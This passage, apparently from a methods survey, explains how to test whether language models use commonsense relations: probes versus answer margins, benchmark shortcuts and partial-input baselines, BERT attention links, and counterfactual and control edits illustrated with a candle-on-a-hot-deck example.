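When a probe succeeds but the model answers incorrectly, the model may have ignored the information, or it may have used it but failed to give the right answer in the required form. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a clear example of the second case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model said "yes" to all of them. A probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data scored 0.964 in area under the ROC curve.

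Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". A model restricted to those two words says "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero for every conclusion, but when one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, the valid one had the higher margin 89 percent of the time. Most of the information that the probe could read had therefore reached the output, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Moving it from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by lowering the margins until about half were below zero.

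This suggests a way to diagnose other gaps. If the margin ranks the cases well, the model has used the information and only the cut-off is wrong. If a probe can separate the cases but the margin can't, the information isn't affecting the answer. If neither can, there may be nothing to find. For example, when the same model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, both measures were close to chance.

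The sorting isn't always easy. Part of the probe's success on the logic questions came from the conclusions alone, since a probe that never saw the premises still scored 0.817. Correcting the cut-off can also fail. When Villuri and colleagues estimated it from prompts without real content, as Liang and colleagues had done, accuracy rose only to 56 percent. A bias toward certain answers could therefore still explain part of the gap that remained in the geometry study after that correction. It could also partly explain why two models answered "yes" to all of Ding and Zhang's questions, because their accuracy alone doesn't show whether their margins changed with the evidence.

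Larger models can fail simply because they don't answer in the expected format. Qwen3-8B scored 94 percent when it had to choose between "yes" and "no" but 85 percent when it could write freely, mostly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a gap between probe and model accuracy that a problem with the answer format can't easily explain. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that always picks the nearest name gets the first kind of sentence right and the second wrong. Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-14B choose between two paraphrases for 24 sentences of each kind, in three languages. It was right on 96 percent of the "told" kind and 58 percent of the "promised" kind, while the best probe was right on all of them.

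A badly placed cut-off or an awkward format should have hurt both kinds. The pattern fits a model that encodes who is to leave but often relies on the nearest name instead. The perfect score is weaker evidence of that encoding than it seems, because Lu and colleagues tested on only 48 sentences and reported the best result across all layers and five choices of input.

A model can also make some use of information and still answer wrongly. In a task with competing variables, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where the model had named the wrong value. A probe on the last layer still identified the right value 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing among the candidates. The information may have been present but not used, as the paper describes it, or it may have raised the right value's score enough to make it a close second.

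In the candle example, it would therefore help to record the gap between the model's scores for "melt" and "rust" as well as its answer. Suppose the gap is 6 for an ordinary candle. If it is still 6 for a steel candle, the model isn't using the material for this question, even if a probe can read the material well. If the gap falls to 1, the model still answers "melt", but changing the material has affected the scores, which we couldn't tell from the answer alone.

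## Can a model answer commonsense questions without the relation?

Shortcuts can also raise a model's score when it answers questions directly, without a probe. In a multiple-choice question about the candle on the deck, for example, a model could pick "melt" just because the other options read oddly. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts by hiding part of the question, and have also looked inside BERT for signs that it connects the right concepts.

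### How CommonsenseQA uses ConceptNet

In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) described a test of 12,247 questions with five options each. They started from a question concept in ConceptNet, such as "river", and three answer concepts that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation. For "river" and the relation AtLocation, these were "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A crowd worker then wrote one question about rivers for each of the three, with that concept as the only right answer. The question for "bridge" asked where to stand to see water falling without getting wet. The worker also added two wrong options to each question, one that was another concept with the same ConceptNet relation to "river" and one that the worker made up.

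Four of the five options therefore have the same relation to the question concept. A model that could recognize every AtLocation link but had no other information could at best rule out the made-up option and guess among the other four. It would score 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for blind guessing. If the made-up option also fits the relation, as a plausible one might, that advantage disappears. Cui and colleagues instead say that neither of the two added options is linked to the question concept in ConceptNet. The model would then score 33 percent, still well below what trained models achieve.

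ConceptNet lists decoration and providing light among the uses of a candle. If the question is why someone would want a candle during a power cut, a model can't choose between the two from these uses alone. It also has to use the fact that a power cut leaves people in the dark.

A CommonsenseQA question may not be about the relation it came from, because the workers never saw the relation's name. "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation link but is about a social convention. AtLocation supplied 47 percent of the questions and PartOf less than 2 percent. A CommonsenseQA score is also poor evidence about materials, because MadeOf is not among the ten most common relations.

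After training on the questions, the larger BERT answered 55.9 percent correctly, compared with 88.9 percent for people. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the wrong options with random ConceptNet concepts, BERT scored 92.3 percent, so most of the difficulty came from choosing among related concepts. They also sorted 100 questions by type. BERT was right on 78 percent of those with a surface clue, such as one that mentions laughing and asks what someone has "a good sense of" (humor). It was right on only 24 percent of those where the answer had to meet several conditions and a wrong option met just one.

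Memorized links between concepts seem to have hurt BERT on this test. Its score rose to 63.6 percent when the training and test sets shared no question concepts. Talmor and colleagues suggest that a model that memorizes "waterfall" as the answer for "river" will answer incorrectly when the answer to another river question is "bridge". But lexical memorization usually raises a probe's score.

### Hiding part of the question

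In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of every question, train and test a new model on what remains, and see how far the score falls. They do the same with word pairs when they hide one word from a probe.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used this method on a test in which a model has to find the assumption behind an argument. For example, if the argument is that you should take an umbrella because it is raining, the model has to choose between the assumptions that it is bad to get wet and that it is good to get wet. In the best of 20 training runs, BERT chose correctly 77 percent of the time, three percentage points below people with no training in the task. When BERT was given only the two assumptions, its best run still scored 71 percent.

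One clue was the word "not", which appeared in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64 percent of the items. The assumption containing it was right in 61 percent of those items overall but only 52 percent of those in the test set, so BERT must have used other clues as well.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption the right one. If the claim is that you *shouldn't* take an umbrella, the missing assumption is that it is good to get wet. Every assumption is right in one copy and wrong in the other, so its wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is right. On this test, BERT's best run fell to 53 percent, and its average was 50 percent, the same as guessing. This is more convincing than the 71 percent, because it shows how models trained on the full arguments performed when the clues stopped working.

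*Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) reports partial-input tests on the mirrored arguments and three other datasets. ARC consists of school science questions. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods will achieve a practical goal, such as filtering water on a camping trip. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and more training.

| Test | Guessing | Full question | Part shown | Score with that part |
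|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (mirrored) | 50% | 83.1% | Claim and assumptions | 78.5% |
| Arguments (mirrored) | 50% | 83.1% | Reason and assumptions | 50.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | Options | 73.5% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | Options | 24.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | Options | 21.8% |

From the answer options alone, RoBERTa got 80 percent of its usual advantage over guessing on PIQA and about 3 percent on CommonsenseQA. The result for ARC depended on the model. A second model, with extra training on commonsense facts, scored 34.4 percent on ARC from the options alone.

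Branco and colleagues take the 78.5 percent accuracy on arguments without the reason as a sign of shortcuts. Niven and Kao had also warned that models trained on mirrored items could exploit combinations of words in the claims and assumptions. But a person could often choose the right assumption without the reason too. For example, someone who reads that you should take an umbrella can work out that the assumption is probably "it is bad to get wet".

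The researchers looked for a simple cause of the PIQA result and found none. No single word predicted the right option well enough to explain the result. Only 13 percent of the test questions overlapped with text from the models' earlier training, and RoBERTa scored just five points higher on those than on the rest.

Branco and colleagues also used a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. In one ARC question, replacing "ability" with "capacity" in a wrong option changed the answer. These replacements cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.5 to 30.6 percent on PIQA and from 73.8 to 53.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. The PIQA score could fall below chance because the program keeps trying replacements on questions the model first answered correctly. The results show that RoBERTa's answers were sensitive to wording, but a model could be sensitive to wording and still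 use the right relation.

Another of their results suggests that RoBERTa learned more from PIQA than its shortcuts. After training on PIQA alone, the model answered 55.2 percent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Clues specific to PIQA's answer options would hardly help with CommonsenseQA questions.

### Why the options can be enough

Some options are easy to rule out because they make no sense in any context. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) examines HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best ending for a short passage. An older language model wrote the wrong endings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used to check them, marked 85 percent of the questions as having implausible wrong endings, including one that recommended "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Without the passage, Gemma 3 12B still chose the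 right ending 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the full question and 25 percent for guessing.

The same Gemma model scored 77 percent on PIQA without the goal and 86 percent with it. Unlike RoBERTa, Gemma wasn't trained on the shortened questions, so it could not have learned from them what PIQA's right options look like. It probably got much of the 77 percent by judging which option is more sensible. That takes some common sense, but it isn't the same as knowing which method achieves the goal.

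Across the models Chizhov and colleagues tested on HellaSwag, about 68 percent of answers stayed the same when they removed the passage. They conclude that the passage isn't decisive in those cases. However, a model may be able to reach the same answer in two ways. It could choose "melt" from the options alone because "rust" reads oddly, and also choose it from the full question because candles are made of wax. Removing the question would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had used the candle's material when the question was present.

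Newer models can also guess what the missing question was. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that GPT-5 got 55.7 percent of ARC questions right from the options alone. They also read the reasoning that three other models wrote. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time if it chose the right option and 9 percent of the time if it chose a wrong one. The written reasoning may not describe how the models reached their answers, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the questions were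 in the models' training data.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) counted a question as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options without guessing what the real question was. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models answered 83 percent of questions from the options alone, but only 6 percent counted as having a shortcut.

They then gave ten models the full questions. On CommonsenseQA, the models averaged 70 percent accuracy on questions with shortcuts and 78 percent on the others. If shortcuts raised scores, we would expect the opposite, unless the questions with shortcuts were harder in other ways. Poor writing seemed to matter more, as the models averaged 89 percent on questions with at most one writing flaw and 77 percent on those with two or more. A wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the relation.

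A model that can answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it is also given the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 questions selected from six commonsense datasets. They gave the models both the question and the options, and found no sign that the models relied on shortcuts in the options.

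### Why a score near chance doesn't clear a test

RoBERTa's score of 21.8 percent on CommonsenseQA shows that it learned almost nothing useful from the options alone. The score doesn't rule out a shortcut that combines a word in the question with a word in the answer. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed how such a shortcut could arise in pairs of sentences that a model had to label as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They added a code letter to each sentence so that the two letters together revealed the label.

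| Letter in first sentence | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column. If the nine combinations are equally common, knowing one letter doesn't help predict the label, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the code. But a model that sees both sentences can use it to get every label right without understanding either sentence.

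Feng and colleagues found a weaker version of this in real data. A model that saw only the second sentence labeled 70.1 percent of pairs correctly. A model that also saw the last noun of the first sentence labeled 74.6 percent correctly, solving 15 percent of the pairs the first model got wrong. In one pair, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun was "camera". The second model correctly chose "contradiction", apparently because people near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

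CommonsenseQA could contain the same kind of shortcut, since "laughs" in a question may point to "humor" among the options. Cui and colleagues checked for the simplest version by counting how often concepts occur together in a million Wikipedia documents. In 18.2 percent of questions, the right answer was the option that occurred most often with the question concept, slightly less than the 20 percent expected by chance.

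This is good evidence against choosing by raw counts, but a count that corrected for how common each option is might do better. Cui and colleagues also counted only the question concept, but the clue may be in another word. In the humor question, the phrase "a good sense of" would reveal the answer whatever the question concept was.

### Attention links in BERT

Cui and colleagues then argued that BERT does use the relation to answer CommonsenseQA. They trained the smaller BERT on the benchmark, where it reached 58.6 percent accuracy. BERT takes the question with one option at a time as input and scores each pair from the final hidden state of a marker token at the start of the text. The option with the highest score is its answer.

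Each layer of this BERT has 12 attention heads. Each head calculates weights that determine how much one token's hidden state draws on the hidden states of the others. Cui and colleagues measured the weight from the answer concept to the question concept, for example from "countryside" to "bird", and called it a commonsense link. For each head in the top layer, they checked how often BERT chose the option with the strongest link out of the five. The average was 45.9 percent, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. For a comparison link, from the answer concept to the marker token, the average was 18.9 percent.

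The links also correlated with accuracy. When no head in the top layer had its strongest link at the right option, BERT answered 21 percent of the questions correctly. When all 12 heads did, it answered every question correctly, though there were only 36 such questions.

These figures show that the links are associated with BERT's choices, but a strong link needn't mean that BERT has detected the relation. ConceptNet gives cage, windowsill and countryside the same AtLocation relation to bird. A head that only detected AtLocation should link all three to "bird" about equally strongly, so those links wouldn't help BERT choose among them. The heads seem to respond to something closer to how well an option fits the whole question.

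The links in the top layer also come too late to affect the choice. When "countryside" draws on "bird" in that layer, the result goes into the final hidden state of "countryside", but BERT computes its score only from the final hidden state of the marker token. The link can therefore reflect what BERT computed in earlier layers, but it can't cause the answer. Links in lower layers could affect the answer, but the match was much weaker there. Over five training runs, the match averaged 44 percent in the top layer, 25 percent in the layer below, and between 19 and 22 percent in the other ten.

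Cui and colleagues also used attribution scores, which estimate how much each attention weight contributes to the output. With these scores, the difference narrowed to 35.7 percent for the commonsense link against 29.8 percent for the comparison link, which did better in four of the 12 heads. Neither link should affect the output from the top layer, so it is unclear what these scores measured.

Their last experiment comes closer to testing reliance because it changes the model. They used the attribution scores to rank the heads in each layer by how well each head's links picked out an option, then removed heads one at a time. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the highest-ranked heads first.

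But removing the head that links "countryside" to "bird" also removes the attention weights it calculates between all the other tokens, including those that carry information to the marker token. In the top layer, any loss of accuracy must come from removing these other weights. Ranking heads by attribution adds to the problem, because attribution is meant to measure influence on the output, and a head that scores well may be important for reasons unrelated to the link.

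A more informative test would set only the weight between the two concepts to zero, in a layer where it can still affect the answer, and compare the result with zeroing another weight of similar size. Even then, the weight could carry an association between the words instead of the relation. An input edit is a stronger test of reliance because it changes the relation itself.

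## How does an edit to the input test reliance on a relation?

A researcher can test whether a model relies on a relation by asking it a question twice, changing the relation the second time, and comparing the answers. This doesn't require access to hidden states. The comparison needs care, though, because the model can change its answer for reasons other than the changed relation.

### Four edits to the candle question

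The table shows four ways to edit the question about the candle on the hot, wet deck. The last two columns give the expected answers from a model that uses the object's material and from one that has only learned which words go with the object's name.

| Object | What the edit does | Right answer | Model that uses the material | Model that uses only the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | (original) | Melt | Melt | Melt |
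| Iron candle | Changes the relation | Rust | Rust | Melt |
| Nail | Changes the relation | Rust | Rust | Probably rust |
| Taper | Preserves the relation | Melt | Melt | Unclear |
| Blue candle | Control edit | Melt | Melt | Melt |

Only the iron candle clearly separates the two models. "Nail" also changes the material, but people often write about rusty nails, so a model could answer "rust" from the name alone. Replacing "candle" with "taper", which means a thin candle, keeps the wax but removes the word "candle". A model that still answers "melt" doesn't depend on that word, while a model that answers "rust" may not have learned what a taper is. The control edit, "blue", adds one word, just as "iron" does.

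*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists three basic edits: removing, adding, or replacing a concept. Removal is awkward for a commonsense relation because the question never mentions wax. The closest edit is to replace "candle" with "object". The question then has no right answer, but the drop in the model's preference for "melt" shows how much the word "candle" contributed, whether through its material or in some other way.

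### Measuring the change

The model's preference between the two answers is its answer margin:

s(x) = log p(melt) − log p(rust)

where x is the text of the question and p is the probability that the model gives to each word as the next one. The margin equals the gap between the output head's scores for the two words, because turning scores into probabilities subtracts the same amount from both logarithms. A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally likely. At a margin of 6, "melt" is about 400 times as likely as "rust".

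For each question x, the researcher writes one version r with the relation changed and one version c with the control edit. The effect is

E = mean[s(r) − s(x)] − mean[s(c) − s(x)]

In an invented example, suppose the margin is 6.0 for the candle, −1.5 for the iron candle and 5.6 for the blue candle. The relation edit changed the margin by −7.5 and the control edit by −0.4, so the effect is the difference, −7.1. The negative effect means the relation edit moved the model toward "rust", as it should. To average over questions with other answers, the researcher puts the original right answer in place of "melt" and the new right answer in place of "rust".

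If a model is biased toward "melt" whatever the object is, that bias adds about the same amount to every margin, so it largely cancels when we measure the change in margin. A badly placed cut-off, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B answer "yes" to every logic question, therefore doesn't hide the effect of an edit. But positive and negative changes can cancel too. If "blue" raises the margin for half the questions and lowers it for the rest, the average control change can be zero even though the model is unstable, so it helps to also report the average size of the changes, regardless of sign.

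The choice of answer words also affects the result. A model might give "soften" a higher probability than "melt", which would make "melt" look unlikely even though the model predicted the right kind of change. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns that competition between wordings can make simple probability comparisons misleading. Stating both options in the question reduces this problem. Comparing single words is also safer than comparing whole sentences. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), context reliably shifted the probabilities of plausible and implausible words, but not those of the sentences containing them.

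Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and in models that write out their reasoning before answering, the margin depends on what they happen to write. In both cases, the researcher can ask each question many times and compare how often the model answers "melt". One answer per question may not be enough. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B the same questions repeatedly, and its answers varied so much that predicting its most likely answer every time would still have missed some.

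A simpler measure is the number of answers that change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 questions like the candle one correctly. The relation edit changes 140 of its answers, or 70 percent, and the control edit changes 30, or 15 percent, a difference of 55 percentage points. The margin of error is about 7 points if all 30 answers that changed under the control edit also changed under the relation edit, and about 10 points if none of them did.

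Because the test starts with correct answers, some are likely to change after almost any edit, since in a few cases another answer will have scored almost as high. The control edit is meant to account for these changes. But the 55 points aren't the share of questions on which the model relies on the material, because some of the 60 answers that stayed the same may have come close to changing, and some of the 140 that changed may have done so because the model associates "iron" with rust.

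### Why the control edit is needed

Every edit changes the wording as well as the fact the researcher wants to test, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to that fact. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

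The control edit should be about as large as the relation edit. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5 to 60 percent of the tokens in patient descriptions and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the patients could manage at home. Its answers changed 6 percent of the time after the smallest paraphrases and 14 percent after the largest. "Blue candle" is a fair control for "iron candle", but "a decorative candle made entirely of iron" needs a longer one, such as "a decorative candle painted entirely in blue".

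The researchers also checked that their method could detect an effect that should be there. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked whether the patient was male, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 87 percent of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. The same check would be useful for the candle. If the model doesn't answer "iron" when asked what the edited candle is made of, then its answer of "melt" is little evidence of whether it uses the material.

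Counting changed answers can miss a small but real effect. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-32B read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the margin for "professor" by about 0.5 on average. But margins varied so widely between biographies that this shift rarely changed the answer, and gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. In the candle test, a shift of that size would be evidence that the word "iron" has some influence, but the margin should shift far more if the model bases its answer on the material.

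A control edit can also be too strong. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase used as a control may slightly change the meaning of a medical description, so the other edit needs a larger effect to stand out, and a real effect can be missed. Even "blue" could suggest paint, and paint could suggest metal. Averaging over several controls, such as "blue", "tall" and "new", makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

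### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long compared sentences that differ in one detail. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton applied this idea to existing datasets in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowd workers to edit negative film reviews to make them positive, and vice versa. Each edited review had to fit its new label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes.

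The edits can test for shortcuts because workers were not allowed to make unnecessary changes. "Horror" is more common in negative reviews, for example, but workers had no reason to remove it when they made a review positive. A simple classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was right on 80 percent of original test reviews but only 51 percent of revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87 to 82 percent. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the simple classifier on both versions of each review, it scored 84 percent on the originals and 87 percent on the revisions. When they instead doubled the number of original reviews, its score on the revisions rose to only 54 percent.

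They also had workers revise pairs of sentences labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Some workers changed only the first sentence, much like changing the candle's material but keeping the question about melting. BERT, trained on 500,000 original pairs, was 90 percent accurate on original pairs but 54 percent accurate on pairs with a revised first sentence.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew a test well write the edits. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test question, most with a different right answer. The researchers wrote these without looking at any model's output, so that the test wouldn't be tailored to one model's mistakes. The paper also introduced a stricter score, which counts a model as consistent on a set only if it answers the original and every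 edited version correctly. On ten datasets, models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. People's scores fell by at most 7 points on the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested them.

One of their results shows why it helps to score the versions together, since separate scores can suggest more understanding than a program has. A grammar program had to decide which word a phrase belonged to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program was right on 65 percent of the originals and 46 percent of the edited sentences, but it was right on both versions only 17 percent of the time. There were essentially two options and the edit switched the right one, so whenever the program got exactly one version right,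 it had made the same choice twice. These figures imply that it did so for about three-quarters of the pairs, so it was mostly ignoring the phrase.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing one shows that a model gets some nearby cases wrong, but a model that passes could still fail on cases the set leaves out, such as steel candles when the set only includes iron ones.

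*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a single concept affects a model's output. Workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), which resulted in 15,089 texts. Five people labeled every text, and for 99 percent of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The effect of a concept on one review is the model's output for the edited text minus its output for the original, and the average over reviews is the concept's overall effect. The formula for the candle's margin has the same form, with a control edit added.

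People had also given each text an overall star rating, so Abraham and colleagues could compare how much an edit changed a model's rating with how much it changed people's. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's by 1.90. Making the same change to the service raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars but BERT's by 1.42, so BERT gave service too much weight, which a count of changed answers wouldn't have shown.

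They then used the measured effects to check methods that estimate a concept's influence without an edited text, including some that look for a direction in the hidden states. Most of these methods did worse than the crude approach of finding a different review with the desired mix of good and bad aspects and using the model's output for that review in place of the edited one.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits are only approximations, because they don't come from the process that produced the original text. They instead write down a causal model of which concepts influence which others. They change one concept, let the change spread to the concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the new text with everything else held fixed. This defines the effect exactly, but only for synthetic texts.

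An iron candle would be heavier than a wax one and wouldn't burn. Mentioning this in the edited text would make the description more realistic, but it would also give the model extra clues, and the model could then answer "rust" without using the word "iron". For a test of MadeOf, it seems better to change only the material and leave the model to infer the consequences.

### The new word may bring its own answer

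A model that answers "rust" when asked about a nail may have learned only that the two words go together. It might likewise answer "rust" whenever "iron" appears in the question, even if the question is about a candle and something else is made of iron.

One remedy is to design questions in crossed pairs, as Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) do in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*. Each item has two contexts, C₁ and C₂, and two target sentences, T₁ and T₂. For example, someone has an item made of fabric or an item that is liquid, and the targets say that the person can fold it or pour it. The model passes if

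p(T₁ | C₁) > p(T₁ | C₂) and p(T₂ | C₂) > p(T₂ | C₁)

Both comparisons keep the target the same and change only the context, so the model gets no advantage from one target being a more common sentence than the other. But crossing doesn't remove word associations between a context and its target, since "liquid" and "pour" often occur together, just as "iron" and "rust" do. Ivanova and colleagues found that language models did better on items that a simple method based on word vectors also got right, while people's scores depended on this weakly or not at all.

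A stricter test uses the same words in both versions:

- A wax candle and an iron nail are lying on a hot, wet deck. Will the candle melt or rust?
- An iron candle and a wax nail are lying on a hot, wet deck. Will the candle melt or rust?

Both inputs contain "iron", "wax", "candle" and "nail", so the presence of any of these words can't explain a change in the answer. The model has to connect the candle with its material. Asking about the nail as well checks that the model isn't using whichever material comes first. A quicker control edit mentions iron without changing the candle, as in "a candle in an iron holder". If the model answers "rust" to that too, the word "iron" alone was enough to produce the answer.

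Ivanova and colleagues' question generator can also replace object names with invented words. A model has no associations with a "dax", so if it predicts that a wax dax will melt, the answer must come from the rest of the sentence. But the model also can't have learned what a dax is made of, so the test only covers materials that the prompt states.

### Following the prompt or using learned knowledge

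"Iron candle" has the same limitation. The phrase contradicts what the model has learned about candles, and a switch to "rust" shows that the model uses the material stated in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model uses (candle, MadeOf, wax) when the prompt doesn't mention a material. The model might use a stated material if there is one and otherwise rely on the word "candle". It would then pass the iron test without using the fact that candles are made of wax.

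False statements may also affect models unusually strongly. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), models became more likely to output words from statements placed before a question, and false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The effect may be weaker for "iron candle" because the phrase doesn't contain "rust", but the response to a false material may still be atypical.

The alternative is to replace the candle with an object that really is made of another material. This brings back the problem of association, but choosing the object carefully can reduce it. "Candlestick" is useful because it contains the word "candle" but usually names something made of metal, so a model that relies on the associations of "candle" may still answer "melt". Another option is to use objects that appear about equally often near "melt" and "rust" in a large body of text.

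Edits that state a material and edits that name a real object have different weaknesses, so agreement between their results is more convincing than either result alone. If the model changes its answer for the iron candle but not for the candlestick, it probably relies more on stated materials than on what it has learned about what objects are made of, at least for this question.

### The edited text may be unnatural

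A model's training data probably contains very little about iron candles, so its output may change because the phrase is odd rather than because the material is different. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied an extreme version of this problem, in which researchers delete or mask words to see which ones a classifier needs. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and then tests it on a mask token that was not in the training data. Its output for that token can't reflect anything it learned from that data, and depends instead on factors such as the classifier's random initial weights.

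Hase and colleagues removed the same words in five ways to see how much the method of removal matters. On one set of film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 points lower when they replaced the missing words' vectors with zeros than when they used a mask token. Their main remedy was to include inputs with missing words in the training data. This made classifiers up to 23 points more accurate on such inputs and lowered their accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points. The remedy works for a classifier that a researcher is about to train anyway, but is less suitable for an existing language model, because further training could change whether the model relies on the relation.

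Text edits for a language model are easier to make less odd. For example, "a decorative candle made of iron" reads more naturally than "an iron candle". The control can also be about as surprising as the relation edit, such as "a candle shaped like a shoe". If the model's answer changes for the iron candle but not for the shoe-shaped one, surprise probably doesn't explain the change.

Natural wording doesn't guarantee a clean edit. Kaushik and colleagues' workers followed instructions to keep their reviews coherent, but a BERT classifier could still tell revised reviews from original ones 77 percent of the time. Mayne and colleagues avoid editing by using pairs of real records, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. They report that a method from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which removes or replaces one concept at a time, produced medically inconsistent descriptions when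 they applied it to breast cancer data. Real records avoid this problem for patients, but they are harder to find for unusual objects such as iron candles, which few real texts describe.

Researchers now often have one language model write the edits and another check them. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model had to leave the rest of the text unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and could report that an edit was impossible. Claude Sonnet then judged each result, and automatic checks rejected edits that, for example, made the text shorter than 0.75 times or longer than 1.3 times its original length.

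Such checks are imperfect. For *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used two judging models and kept only the edits that both accepted. This kept 93 percent of edits that swapped the gender in a biography but only 41 percent of a sample of *CEBaB*'s human-written edits, which people had overwhelmingly judged successful. The two models often disagreed, so some of the rejected edits were probably fine. They also accepted some bad edits. Klein had two further models check accepted edits that added or removed a negation, and they flagged 12 to 22 percent for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for breaking the text.

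### Another cue may keep the answer the same

A model that uses the candle's material may also associate "candle" with "melt", so its answer can stay the same after the material changes. Changing the two cues separately and together addresses this problem. The margins in this table are invented.

| | Called a candle | Called a nail |
|---|---|---|
| **Made of wax** | 6 | 5 |
| **Made of iron** | 5 | −3 |

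Changing only the material lowers the margin from 6 to 5, and so does changing only the name. Changing both lowers it by 9, to −3. If the effects of the two cues simply added up, the margin for an iron nail would be 4, so 7 points of the drop appear only when both change. The material decides the answer whenever the name doesn't already point to "melt", but someone who tried only the iron candle would conclude that the material hardly matters.

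Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier research for varying one concept at a time, which can't reveal such combinations. Their record pairs differ in up to two features. Larger combinations soon become impractical to test, since covering every combination of k cues takes 2^k versions of each question, or 32 for five cues. A researcher has to guess which cues are likely to matter. The weather is an obvious candidate in the deck question, so it is worth checking whether the material has the same effect on a cool, wet deck.

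### Comparing the probe's reading with the answer

Even a clean edit doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the hidden state that a probe reads. The word "iron" is part of the input, so it can affect every hidden state computed after it. It might change the state that the probe reads but change the answer through other states. Klein notes that editing the text in this way shows what affects a probe's score, not what the model computes with that information. To find out whether the answer depends on a particular state, a researcher has to change that state directly with an activation edit.

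Running the probe on both versions of each question is still informative. Suppose a probe predicts whether the object is made of wax or iron. The researcher records whether the edit changes the probe's prediction and whether it changes the model's answer. The table continues the earlier example, in which the relation edit changed 140 of 200 answers. All of its numbers are invented.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
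|---|---|---|
| **Probe's reading changes** | 125: the model may be using what the probe reads | 35: the new material is decodable, but doesn't decide the answer |
| **Probe's reading stays the same** | 15: the model is using something the probe misses | 25: the edit had no visible effect on either |

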